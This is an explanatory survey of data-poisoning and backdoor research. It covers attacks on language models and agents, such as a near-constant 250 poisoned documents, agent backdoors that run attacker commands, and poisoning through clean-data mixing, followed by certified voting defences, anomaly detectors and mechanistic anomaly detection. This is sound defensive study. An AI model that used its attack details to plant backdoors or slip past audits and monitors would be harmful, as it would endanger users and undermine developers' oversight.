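Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data. It may be meant to make a model worse in general, or to have a narrower effect, such as creating a backdoor. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. For example, a model with a backdoor might classify X-rays correctly unless a certain small mark appears in the corner, and then always answer "no pneumonia".

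The corruption happens during training but does harm only on particular test inputs, so clean test accuracy doesn't reveal it. If none of the 10,000 scans in a test set has the mark, the backdoor doesn't affect the score. Even if one of them did, the score would fall by only 0.01 percentage points.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) analyses backdoor attacks in a model simple enough to solve exactly, a single artificial neuron trained on two overlapping clouds of points. When the poisoned fraction is small, the loss of accuracy on clean data is proportional to its square, so halving the fraction cuts the loss to a quarter. In a linear model, an attacker with 100 times fewer poisoned examples needs a trigger 10 times as strong. If the model can learn a new feature from the data, as deep networks do, the trigger needs to be only about 3.2 times as strong.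 The ability to learn features thus makes networks easier to poison as well as more useful, and a security audit based on linear models would underestimate the danger. In experiments with real networks on small images, feature learning also lowered the required trigger strength at every poisoned fraction.

### Why the number of poisoned documents matters

Language models learn from large amounts of web text, to which almost anyone can contribute. Until recently, researchers usually described a poisoning attack by the fraction of this text that the attacker controls. If an attack's success depended on that fraction, larger models would be harder to poison, because developers train them on more text and the attacker would need to supply proportionally more poisoned text.

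*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025), by researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, reported that a simple backdoor needs about the same number of poisoned documents across the model sizes it tested. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a standard ratio for efficient training. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They ran each of these eight set-ups three times with 100, three times with 250 and three times with 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the text, which made 72 models in all.

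The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues measured the effect by the rise in perplexity, a score that is higher for less probable text. A rise of 50 meant noticeably degraded text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. The largest model was about as vulnerable as the smallest, although it had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

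The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them contain about 420,000 tokens. The last column of the table shows how many such documents would fit within a limit of 0.001% of the training text.

| Model parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents allowed by a 0.001% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 71 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 238 |
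| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 833 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1,548 |

The same limit would allow fewer than 100 poisoned documents in the smallest model's training data, but six times the sufficient 250 in the largest model's. A limit stated as a fraction η therefore gives less protection as the dataset grows, at least against this kind of attack. A random audit of a given size also becomes less likely to find the poisoned documents. If the largest model's training text consisted of 260 million documents, an audit of 10,000 would have about a 1% chance of including any of the 250.

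This is consistent with the 2η guarantee for classifiers, which bounds the average error on clean inputs. At η = 0.00016%, the guarantee allows errors on about three inputs in a million. If the trigger is rarer than that in ordinary use, a classifier can fail every time it appears and still satisfy the guarantee. An attacker who supplies the trigger on purpose changes the test distribution, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

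Souly and colleagues got similar results when they changed the behaviour or the stage of training. One backdoor switched a model's output from English to German, and another, planted during fine-tuning, made a model comply with harmful requests. In the fine-tuning experiments, the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. But further training on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor. They also did not test whether backdoors planted in pre-training survive the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant.

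Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* for models that act as agents and run commands on a user's computer. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token training text and then put the models through three stages of clean post-training. When the trigger was a kind of text that occurs naturally in users' requests, the 4-billion-parameter model ran the attacker's command within 32 attempts for 92.7% of requests. The rate was 51.9% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 13.1% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model. All three were trained on the same amounts of clean and poisoned text, so the difference comes from their size.

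Standard benchmarks did not reveal the poisoning. After pre-training, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5%, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. Hu and colleagues recommend tracking where training text comes from and checking an agent's commands before they run, since the harmful action has to appear in those commands whatever the trigger is.

Their results also show that 250 documents are not always enough. With a rare string as the trigger, the largest model's rate was 20% in one run at 0.1% poisoning. It fell to 1.4% when they cut the poison to 0.0005%, which was still 2,500 documents. More complicated behaviour, or behaviour that must survive post-training, seems to need more examples. Some documents may also never reach the model. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimate whether text posted on public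 discussion pages survives web crawling and data cleaning, and conclude that such pages are a feasible route for an attack.

Adding clean data can strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers generated by a copy of it that had been told to answer in German. The lists contained no German, but every prompt included the name Michael. Trained on these lists alone, the model never answered in German. Clarke and colleagues then added 100,000 similar lists from an ordinary copy, with prompts that gave the user another name or none, which reduced the poisoned share to less than 5%. Trained on the mixture, the model answered in German to 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

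Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean lists help the model link the German to the name. Every poisoned example contains both the name and the task of continuing a list, so a model trained only on these examples can learn to associate the German with the task, and the name then has little influence. The clean lists show the same task without the name, which makes the name a better predictor of the German. The effect required a minimum number of poisoned examples. In a dataset of fixed size, it was strongest when 30% of the examples were poisoned and vanished at 0% and 100%. A developer who tests a suspicious batch by training on it alone could therefore find nothing wrong.

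The corrupted fraction remains useful for predicting general damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on partly corrupted text without a backdoor and measured their perplexity on clean text. The increase in perplexity was roughly proportional to a power of the corrupted fraction. For a smooth training objective, theory predicts a power of 2, so a tenth of the corruption does a hundredth of the damage. The measured powers were not whole numbers, and they varied with model size and training length. Halder and colleagues reproduce such powers in a regression model with heavy-tailed data. In one case, the power is 1.5 if data are plentiful relative to the number of parameters, so cutting the corruption to a tenth would leave 3% of the damage. Otherwise the power is 0.67, and the same cut would leave 22%.

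### Voting among models trained on separate parts

Some defences give a guarantee stated as a number of poisoned examples. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) trains many models on separate parts of the data and combines their predictions by vote.

1. A fixed rule assigns each training example to one of k parts, using only the content of that example.
2. The developers train one classifier on each part, with fixed random seeds so that the same data always produce the same classifier.
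3. For each new input, the ensemble returns the class with the most votes.

Adding or removing one example changes only one part, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose 100 classifiers vote 70 to 30 for "pneumonia". If an attacker adds 19 examples and each one flips a vote, "pneumonia" still wins 51 to 49, so adding or removing up to 19 examples cannot change the answer, whatever they contain. A twentieth could produce a tie, which the ensemble breaks by a fixed order of the classes.

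Replacing an example counts as removing one and adding another, and the two may fall in different parts, so the same vote protects against only 9 arbitrary replacements. If the attacker can change labels but not images, the developers can assign examples to parts by image alone, and the vote then protects against 19 changed labels.

The developers don't need clean data to compute this certificate. If the existing dataset contains up to 19 added examples, the ensemble's answer is the same as it would have been without them. That answer may still be wrong, because the certificate covers only the effect of the poison. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the protection extends to inputs with a trigger, provided the trigger would not fool a model trained on clean data.

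The drawback is that each classifier learns from only a small share of the data. Levine and Feizi measured this on MNIST's handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The table gives the certified number that holds for at least half of the test images, counting only images that the ensemble classifies correctly.

| Dataset and type of poisoning | Parts | Certified number | Clean accuracy |
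|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, any added or removed examples | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% |
| Digits, any added or removed examples | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% |
| Photographs, any added or removed examples | 50 | 9 | 70.2% |
| Photographs, any added or removed examples | 250 | 5 | 55.7% |
| Photographs, changed labels only | 50 | 25 | 90.9% |
| Photographs, changed labels only | 1,000 | 392 | 89.0% |

Ordinary networks trained on all 50,000 photographs get well over 90% right, so the general guarantee lowers accuracy by more than 20 points and covers only 9 examples. Splitting the data into more parts makes the result worse, because the individual classifiers become too weak to agree. The guarantee against changed labels lowers accuracy much less, because all the classifiers can learn visual features from the complete set of unlabelled images. Splitting the data affects rare classes most. If an archive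 has 80 cases of a rare disease and the developers split it at random into 100 parts, about 45 of the parts will contain no cases.

Later methods produce stronger certificates from the same data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) trains the classifiers on overlapping subsets, and *Run-Off Election* (2023) adds a second vote between the two leading classes. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, calculate how many changed labels each classifier can withstand, instead of pessimistically assuming that one is enough to change its vote. If ten classifiers vote 7 to 3, the ordinary certificate covers a single changed label. If changing the vote of any one of the seven takes at least 20 changed labels, an attacker needs at least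 40 to produce a tie, so the new certificate covers 39. On CIFAR-10, their method with the data split into 10 parts certified up to 26.5% more changed labels than the ordinary method with 1,000 parts. The exact calculation applies to idealised networks of infinite width.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends voting to language models. Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 examples of tool use into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a small model on each. For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the ensemble produce a different valid tool call. The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. But running all 500 copies in turn on one processor took 150 seconds per request, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model.

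Longer answers are harder to certify, because a change in one token affects all the tokens after it. With 20 copies of one model and plain voting, Ghitu and Wicker guaranteed an average of about six unchanged tokens against one poisoned example, and half a token against nine. The ensembles did better against actual attacks than their guarantees. When 10% of the fine-tuning data was poisoned, the most successful attack on a single model worked 48.9% of the time, and the ensemble reduced that to 5.7%.

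These certificates cover only the fine-tuning data. All the copies start from the same pre-trained model, so a backdoor in that model could influence every vote. To certify an answer against 250 poisoned documents in the pre-training text by plain voting, developers would need at least 500 agreeing models, each trained from scratch on its own small share of the text.

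## Detecting anomalous inputs after training on clean data

A model trained on clean chest scans can receive a side view or a scan of a knee. Dietterich gives the example of a self-driving car trained in Europe that encounters a kangaroo in Australia. If the car's classifier has no category for kangaroos, any label it assigns will be wrong.

Filtering the training data doesn't help in these cases, because the training data are already clean. The developers could look for a better classifier, or try to recognise the anomalous inputs and handle them separately.

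### Why a different classifier does not help

Suppose a classifier errs on a fraction e of clean cases, and an adversary may replace a fraction δ of the test cases with any scans and any labels. Only a fraction δ of the cases change, so the error rate can rise by at most δ. The adversary can always achieve this rise by taking cases that the classifier gets right and replacing each one with a scan whose label differs from the classifier's answer. The error stops rising only when no correct cases are left, so

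worst-case error = min(e + δ, 1)

The increase is the same for every classifier. If δ is 5%, a model with a clean error of 4% has a worst-case error of 9%, and a model with a clean error of 6% has a worst-case error of 11%. The classifier with the lowest clean error therefore also has the lowest worst-case error, and no training method can remove the extra 5 points. If the 5% of cases that the adversary may replace are chosen at random, the worst-case errors are 8.8% and 10.7%, so the first model is still better.

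This argument depends on the adversary's freedom to choose labels. If the replacements were side views with correct diagnoses, a model that happened to classify side views well would lose less accuracy. But developers who have only front views can't tell which model that is.

A system that flags a strange scan and sends it to a radiologist avoids misreading the scan, but takes up the radiologist's time. Detection works only if anomalous inputs differ from clean ones in something the detector measures. It can't stop an adversary who puts the wrong label on an ordinary front-view scan, because nothing in the image shows that the label is wrong. Some methods for declining to answer have proven error rates, but most detectors just compare a score with a threshold, without such a guarantee.

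### How detectors score an input

A detector gives each input a score, and a higher score means a stranger input. The main families differ in what counts as normal.

One approach is to fit a probability distribution to the clean data and treat improbable inputs as strange. With a normal distribution, this amounts to using the Mahalanobis distance,

√( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

where μ is the mean of the clean data and Σ is their covariance matrix. Suppose brightness and contrast each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. A scan that is 2 above average on both is at a distance of 2.1. A scan that is 2 above average in brightness and 2 below in contrast is at a distance of 8.9, although neither value is unusual by itself. Normal here means close to a single centre. If the clean scans come from two machines and form two separate clouds, a faulty scan halfway between them gets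 a low score.

The k-nearest-neighbours (kNN) score avoids this problem. It is the distance from the new input to the k-th closest clean example, so an input counts as normal if it is close to at least k clean examples, wherever they are. The local outlier factor also considers how closely packed those neighbours are. A scan 3 units from its neighbours is anomalous if they are 1 unit apart, but not if they are 5 units apart. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at a random value of a randomly chosen measurement, and gives high scores to inputs that it separates from the rest in only a few splits.

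One-class models learn a region that contains the clean data. A one-class support vector machine (SVM) fits a boundary around the data. Deep SVDD trains a neural network f to map clean examples close to a centre c by minimising the average of ‖f(x) − c‖². The anomaly score of a new input x is the same squared distance. Developers must prevent the network from mapping every input to c, which would make the loss zero but give anomalies the same score as clean data.

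Reconstruction methods usually rely on an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input to a short code and then rebuilds it.

1. Train the autoencoder to rebuild clean scans as accurately as possible.
2. Run a new scan x through it to get a rebuilt version, x̂.
3. Use the reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖, as the score.

Normal then means anything the network can rebuild. That may include some obvious faults, such as a blank frame, which is easy to compress.

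Developers can also compute an anomaly score from the diagnostic classifier itself. The simplest score is 1 minus the highest probability the classifier gives to any class. The energy score uses the raw outputs z that the classifier converts into probabilities, and equals −ln Σ exp(z_c), summed over the classes c. Raw outputs of 10 and 8 give the same probabilities as 2 and 0 (88% and 12%), but the energies are −10.1 and −2.1, so the second input gets a higher anomaly score. Both scores are lowest for inputs that produce a strong response for some class. An ordinary scan with an ambiguous shadow may therefore get a high score, while a side view that the classifier confidently labels "pneumonia" gets a low one.

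Another option is to apply a distance score to the features in one of the classifier's inner layers. These features tend to describe an image's content better than raw pixels do. But the classifier learned them for diagnosis, so they may leave out whatever makes a new input unusual.

### False alarms and thresholds

Suppose 1% of scans are anomalous, and a detector flags 95% of the anomalous scans and 5% of the normal ones. Out of 10,000 scans, it flags 95 of the 100 anomalies and 495 of the 9,900 normal scans. Only 95 of the 590 flags, or 16%, are right. If 10% of scans were anomalous, 68% of the same detector's flags would be right.

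Whether 16% is good enough depends on how long it takes to check a flag and how much harm a missed anomaly does. If a check takes one minute and a missed anomaly does as much harm as 50 wasted minutes, the hospital spends 590 minutes on checks to avoid harm equivalent to 4,750 wasted minutes. If it wants half of the flags to be right, it must reduce the false-alarm rate to about 1% without missing more anomalies.

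Setting a threshold requires only clean data.

1. Set aside clean scans that played no part in fitting the detector.
2. Score them and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. For a false-alarm rate of 5% and 1,000 scans, use the 951st score as the threshold.

If a new scan comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 50/1,001, or just under 5%. This chance is an average over possible sets of clean scans. Setting a low false-alarm rate requires many clean scans, because the threshold then depends on the few highest scores. With 200 scans and a target of 1%, the threshold is the second-highest score, and there is a 9% chance that the real false-alarm rate exceeds 2%.

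The developers cannot use the clean scans alone to estimate what share of anomalies the detector will catch. They need examples of anomalies, and the estimate applies only to anomalies of the same kind.

### What AUROC conceals

Researchers usually summarise a detector by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random anomaly gets a higher score than a random normal input, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC does not depend on how common anomalies are, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors, but it does not show what share of flags are false alarms. If the scores of normal and anomalous inputs follow Gaussian distributions of equal width, the detector that catches 95% of anomalies and flags 5% of normal inputs has an AUROC of 0.99, yet 84% of its flags in the hospital would be wrong.

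Detectors with the same AUROC can also behave very differently. Suppose detector A scores nine in ten anomalies above every normal scan and the rest below every normal scan, while detector B scores every anomaly above exactly 90% of normal scans.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Anomalies caught with 1% false alarms | 90% | 0% |
| Anomalies caught with 10% false alarms | 90% | 100% |

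A hospital that can tolerate only 1% false alarms should choose A, but AUROC does not show this. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is a better measure when anomalies are rare. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are anomalies, and AUPRC averages it over thresholds that catch different shares of the anomalies. A detector that guesses at random has an AUPRC about equal to the anomaly rate, which is 0.01 in this example.

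### Results on benchmarks

In *ADBench* (2022), Han, Hu and colleagues compared 30 methods on 57 datasets, mostly tables of measurements from fields such as medicine and finance. They trained on 70% of each dataset and tested on the rest. Fourteen of the methods used no labels, 7 used a few and 9 were ordinary supervised classifiers. The training data contained anomalies at the same rate as the test data, so the results do not show how well the detectors work after training on clean data.

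None of the 14 unsupervised methods was statistically better than the others. Their average AUROC ranged from 0.53 for Deep SVDD to 0.73 for the isolation forest. With labels for only 1% of the anomalies, most semi-supervised methods beat the best unsupervised one.

The averages combine different kinds of anomaly, so Han and colleagues also generated four kinds artificially. Local anomalies are scattered around the normal clusters, somewhat more widely than the normal data. Global anomalies can fall anywhere in the range of the data or slightly beyond it. Dependency anomalies have ordinary values for each measurement but lack the usual relationships between measurements. Clustered anomalies form groups away from the normal data. The table gives the average AUROC of five of the methods.

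| Method | Local | Global | Dependency | Clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local outlier factor | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| kNN | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Isolation forest | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| One-class SVM | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| Deep SVDD | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

The local outlier factor was best for local anomalies and worse than guessing for clustered ones. Contaminated training data probably explain much of the poor result on clustered anomalies, because a new anomaly from a cluster has other anomalies as close neighbours, so its neighbourhood looks ordinary. For every kind of anomaly except clustered ones, most methods that used labels did worse than the best unsupervised method for that kind. So knowing what kind of anomaly to expect can help more than having some labelled examples.

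Newer methods are designed to remove the need to choose a detector. In *From Zero to Hero*, Ding, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a network called OutFormer on a very large number of artificial datasets with labelled outliers. For a new task, OutFormer takes the clean training examples and the test inputs, and gives each test input a score without further training. They tested it on ADBench's datasets and more than 1,400 others, with only normal examples in each dataset's training data.

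OutFormer had the best average rank among 12 methods on ADBench's datasets, although its lead in AUROC over kNN, a decades-old method that takes a few lines of code, was just short of statistical significance. Across all the datasets, OutFormer had a higher AUROC than kNN on 45%, a lower one on about 41% and the same on the rest. On AUPRC, which matters more when anomalies are rare, OutFormer was significantly better than every other method.

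### Benchmarks that rank anomalies as normal

Real anomalies are scarce, so researchers often make a benchmark from an ordinary labelled dataset. They leave one class out, train the detector on the others without labels, and count the left-out class as anomalous. *Testing the Test* (Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues, June 2026) showed that this design can give unstable or even inverted rankings.

The problem arises when the missing class lies among the others. Suppose the normal images vary in brightness from 0 to 100, mostly near 50, and every image in the missing class lies between 45 and 55. A score based on distance from the centre or on local density then ranks the missing class as more normal than most of the normal images, and AUROC falls below 0.5.

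Ascárate and colleagues measure this overlap as "leakage", the average share of an image's nearest neighbours that belong to a different class. They tested three detectors (kNN, isolation forest and local outlier factor) on three datasets, leaving out each of the ten classes in turn, for 30 combinations per dataset. On raw pixels, leakage was 0.24 for Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and only one combination had an AUROC below 0.5. For the photographs in CIFAR-10, leakage was 0.76, and 13 combinations had an AUROC below 0.5.

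Reversing the score would not solve this, because the right direction depends on which class is missing, and nobody knows in advance what anomalies will appear. Leakage is also an imperfect warning. When the detectors used an autoencoder's codes for Fashion-MNIST instead of pixels, leakage stayed about the same, but seven combinations fell below 0.5. All these results come from fairly simple representations of the images, and better features might separate the classes.

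A hospital worried about side views should test its detector on side views. Testing it on pneumonia, after leaving pneumonia out of the training data, doesn't measure how well it detects side views, because a scan with pneumonia looks much more like a healthy front view than a side view does.

### When the training data hide anomalies

Dietterich (2020) distinguishes a "clean" setting, in which all the training data are normal, from an "unsupervised" one, in which the training and test data both contain anomalies. Developers often assume their training data are clean without checking every example. If the archive contains some side views, an autoencoder learns to rebuild those too, and their anomaly scores fall. A threshold set on contaminated data may also be too high, because some of the highest scores belong to hidden anomalies. If 5% of the supposedly clean scans are anomalies and have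 the highest scores, a threshold meant to flag 5% of normal scans flags hardly any.

Anomalies in the training data harm detection to varying degrees. *Robust Anomaly Detection Under Contaminated Data* (Donné, Davis and colleagues, 2026) compared nine methods on industrial data. For faults in trucks, the scores of normal and faulty trucks overlapped more as the share of anomalies in the training data rose from 1.7% to 45.9%. A method that repeatedly removes the highest-scoring examples and retrains degraded less than a plain autoencoder. However, Donné and colleagues raised the share by deleting normal examples, so the smaller training set may account for some of the decline in performance.

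On data from computer servers, contamination did less harm on average, and its effect varied greatly between machines. The autoencoder's performance tended to drop more when a machine's anomalies were scattered than when they were close together (correlation 0.40). Scattered anomalies may distort more of what the network learns as normal, but the correlation is too weak to predict the drop on a given machine.

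No method was best on all the datasets, and those that clean the data repeatedly can require training up to 50 autoencoders. A little checked data helped considerably. On three of the datasets, the method with the best average score used labels for 5% of the clean examples, and the same method came last without them. *Understanding and Mitigating Data Contamination in Deep Anomaly Detection* (Wu et al., 2022) instead adds a small set of labelled anomalies and trains the detector not to learn them, which takes much less work than cleaning the whole training set.

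Anomalies hidden in the training data can be useful as examples of what to flag. In *Latent Outlier Exposure for Anomaly Detection with Contaminated Data*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2022) train a single network with two opposing losses. With Deep SVDD, the loss for normal examples is ‖f(x) − c‖², which pulls them towards the centre c, and the loss for anomalies is 1/‖f(x) − c‖², which pushes them away. The examples are unlabelled, so the method estimates the labels during training.

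1. Assume that a fraction α of the training data is anomalous.
2. For each example, subtract the anomaly loss from the normal loss. An example at distance 0.5 from the centre gets 0.25 − 4 = −3.75, and one at distance 3 gets 9 − 0.11 = 8.89.
3. Treat the fraction α with the highest results as anomalies and the rest as normal.
4. Adjust the network to reduce the loss that applies to each example, and return to step 2.

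At test time, the score is the normal loss alone, because new anomalies may differ from those in the training data. The search for labels is a best-case, min-min search like the ones for corrupted training data, and it can also settle on wrong labels. If the method labels some normal examples as anomalies, the next step pushes them further from the centre, which makes them look even more anomalous. A "soft" version reduces this risk by giving suspected anomalies half of each loss.

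Qiu and colleagues tested both versions on surveillance video of a walkway, where the anomalies were unusual objects and events. The table gives AUROC for different shares of anomalous frames in the training data.

| Training method | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the contamination | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Drop suspected anomalies | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Two losses, hard labels | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
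| Two losses, soft labels | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.72 |

The hard version was worse than doing nothing at every contamination level. The soft version was the best of the four, but with 30% contamination it only matched an older method designed for video.

On 30 tabular datasets with 10% contamination, the two-loss approach consistently beat both ignoring and dropping the anomalies, and on some datasets it did better than training on clean data. The tests favoured this approach because Qiu and colleagues set α to the true contamination rate and made the hidden anomalies by adding noise to anomalies from the test set. Hidden anomalies would help less if they differed from the test anomalies, for example if an archive contained hidden side views but the task was to detect scans of knees.

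### Detecting unusual behaviour from internal activity

Some inputs look ordinary but make a model behave unusually. A backdoor's trigger phrase may consist of common words, so a detector that examines only the text has little evidence of an anomaly. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which Paul Christiano proposed in 2022, instead looks for inputs that the model processes differently from trusted ones. Developers do not need to guess the trigger or understand everything the model does.

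Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) of EleutherAI tested the idea in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on sets of questions about subjects such as arithmetic and city populations. Each prompt contained a name. For 16 names the models learned to answer correctly, as "Alice" would, and for 16 others they learned to follow a faulty rule, as "Bob" would.

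The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with four of the Alice-type names. Johnston and colleagues then tested them on hard questions with names of both types that were not in the detectors' training data. A good detector would give higher scores to the Bob-type prompts. An earlier version used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could succeed just by reacting to the name. Adding names made most of the tasks harder.

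Most detectors applied a standard score to the model's activations, the numbers its inner layers compute for a prompt. Others used attribution, an estimate of how much the answer would change if the researchers altered one component of the model, for example by replacing that component's output with its average. The "quantum entropy" score also used the test prompts, without labels. Much like the spectral filter for training data, it finds directions in which the activations vary more on the test prompts than on the trusted ones. The table shows the average AUROC over the question sets.

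| Features and score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Attribution, local outlier factor | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Activations, quantum entropy | 0.94 | 0.79 |

The quantum entropy score needs a collection of test prompts, so it is better suited to reviewing a model's behaviour afterwards than to stopping the first bad action.

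These averages hide large differences between tasks. On every arithmetic task, the best detector for each model had an AUROC of at least 0.97. On questions about city populations, the best one reached 0.99 for Mistral but only 0.58 for Llama. Llama did answer these questions differently for the two types of name, so the detectors missed unusual behaviour that was there. The correct answer also changed from "true" on the easy population questions to "false" on the hard ones, which complicated detection by making normal test prompts look different from the training prompts, though Mistral's detectors faced the same shift.

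The quantum entropy score for Mistral also had an AUROC of 0.93 on questions where the faulty rule happened to give the correct answer, so a high score did not necessarily mean a wrong answer. Such a score can help catch a change in how the model works before it does harm, but a developer who wants to flag only wrong answers would count many of these flags as false alarms.

Trying more kinds of detector did not solve the problem. In EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, attribution methods did not consistently beat simpler methods based on activations. Different activation scores mostly succeeded and failed on the same tasks, with correlations of 0.97 or more between some pairs. Attribution scores were less similar to activation scores, but combining the two types did not improve average performance.

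In a second update, EleutherAI found that the detectors' success depended largely on the distance between the average activations for the two types of prompt, relative to the overall spread. Developers can measure that distance only if they already have examples of the unusual behaviour, so they can't use it to find out in advance whether a detector will work.

EleutherAI also tried the Mahalanobis score on adversarial images, which are altered slightly to fool an image classifier. It reported an AUROC of about 0.8 for a standard classifier, but no better than chance for one trained to resist such images. It did not test images designed to fool both the classifier and the detector. After the results on Llama, EleutherAI lowered the priority of this work, noting that a model could develop anomalous behaviour that matters in practice but that these methods would not reliably detect.

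## Declining to answer when test inputs can be anything

A detector with a well-chosen threshold flags few clean inputs, but the threshold does not limit the errors a model makes on the inputs that pass. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) proved the first useful limits on such errors that hold for any test inputs, including ones an adversary picks. Their method produces a selective classifier, which may decline to answer on some inputs. The method looks at the unlabelled test inputs before deciding which to refuse.

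The method assumes that the training data is clean and that each input has a fixed correct label. An adversary can send the hospital any scan, but can't change its true diagnosis.

### Why refusals must depend on the test inputs

Suppose a classifier errs on 1% of clean scans, and the developers have fixed in advance which scans it will refuse. An adversary who finds one error that it doesn't refuse can send that scan 1,000 times, with a tiny change to each copy. Each copy looks like an ordinary scan and only their number is suspicious, so nobody can notice the attack without looking at the test inputs together. Many similar errors can also occur without an adversary. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a model trained on lung scans from before 2019 that is then used on many similar cases of COVID-19.

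Their simplest example is a rule that gives a positive answer on one interval of numbers and a negative answer elsewhere. Suppose a blood marker indicates a disease only between two unknown values. In the training data, patients with readings of 10, 20, 30, 61 and 70 are healthy, and patients with readings of 42 and 55 are ill. The interval must then cover 42 to 55, starting somewhere between 30 and 42 and ending somewhere between 55 and 61. A classifier that refuses readings in those two gaps and answers all others makes no errors, whatever the test readings are.

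Now suppose every training patient is healthy. If there is a disease interval, it lies inside a single gap between neighbouring training readings (or beyond the lowest or highest one), but the data do not show which. The classifier can, for example, decline to answer for patients in any gap that contains more than five test patients, and answer "healthy" everywhere else. All the ill test patients are in one gap, so it makes at most five errors.

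Without the test readings, the developers would have to decide in advance whether the classifier should answer in each gap. If it answers "healthy" in some gap, every test patient might fall there and be ill. If it refuses in all the gaps, it refuses almost every new patient, even when nothing has changed.

### What the guarantee covers

Goldwasser and colleagues call their guarantee PQ learning, after the letters they use for the training distribution (P) and the test distribution (Q). An algorithm PQ-learns a class of rules if, for any two distributions and any true rule in the class, it satisfies

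refusal rate on P_train + error rate on P_test ≤ ε

with probability at least 1 − δ, given enough data. The error rate is the share of all test inputs that the classifier answers wrongly. If it refuses 90% of test inputs and answers 1% of the total wrongly, then 10% of the answers it gives are wrong.

The guarantee limits refusals on the training distribution because no fixed limit makes sense for the test distribution. If every test scan is a side view, the classifier should perhaps refuse them all. But total variation distance limits the change in the refusal rate, as it does for the error rate:

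refusal rate on P_test ≤ refusal rate on P_train + TV(P_train, P_test)

If 20% of test scans are side views and the rest are ordinary front views, the distance between the training and test distributions is 0.2. A classifier that rejects 1% of training scans then rejects at most 21% of test scans.

This bound can be very loose. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a classifier that judges whether mushrooms are edible, trained on 100 equally common species. The test data contain ten equally common species, nine of them familiar and one new. The total variation distance is 0.1 for the new species plus 9 × (0.1 − 0.01) for the familiar ones, or 0.91. A classifier that refuses no training species could therefore refuse up to 91% of test mushrooms under the bound, although it needs to refuse only the 10% that belong to the new species.

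A second bound relies on each familiar species being at most ten times as common in the test data as in training. If the classifier refuses 1% of training mushrooms, it refuses at most 10% of test mushrooms from familiar species. Including the new species, it refuses at most 20% of all test mushrooms.

### The Rejectron algorithm

Rejectron achieves the guarantee by searching for rules that fit the training data as well as the chosen classifier does but give different answers on the test data.

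1. Train a classifier h on the labelled training examples by ERM.
2. Among the rules in the class, find the rule c that maximises (the share of test inputs that the algorithm has not yet refused and on which c and h disagree) − Λ × (the share of training examples on which they disagree).
3. If this score is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, refuse every input, now or in future, on which c and h disagree, and return to step 2.

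The weight Λ is n + 1, where n is the number of training examples. Disagreement with h on even one training example then outweighs disagreement on all the test inputs, so the algorithm never refuses a training example. Developers can carry out step 2 by running ordinary ERM on an artificial dataset that contains Λ copies of each training example with h's label and one copy of each remaining test input with the opposite label.

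The stopping rule limits the errors, and the algorithm does not need to identify which of the competing rules is the true one. The true rule is in the class and agrees with h on all the training examples. If h were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs that it still answers, the true rule would score above ε in step 2, and the algorithm would not have stopped.

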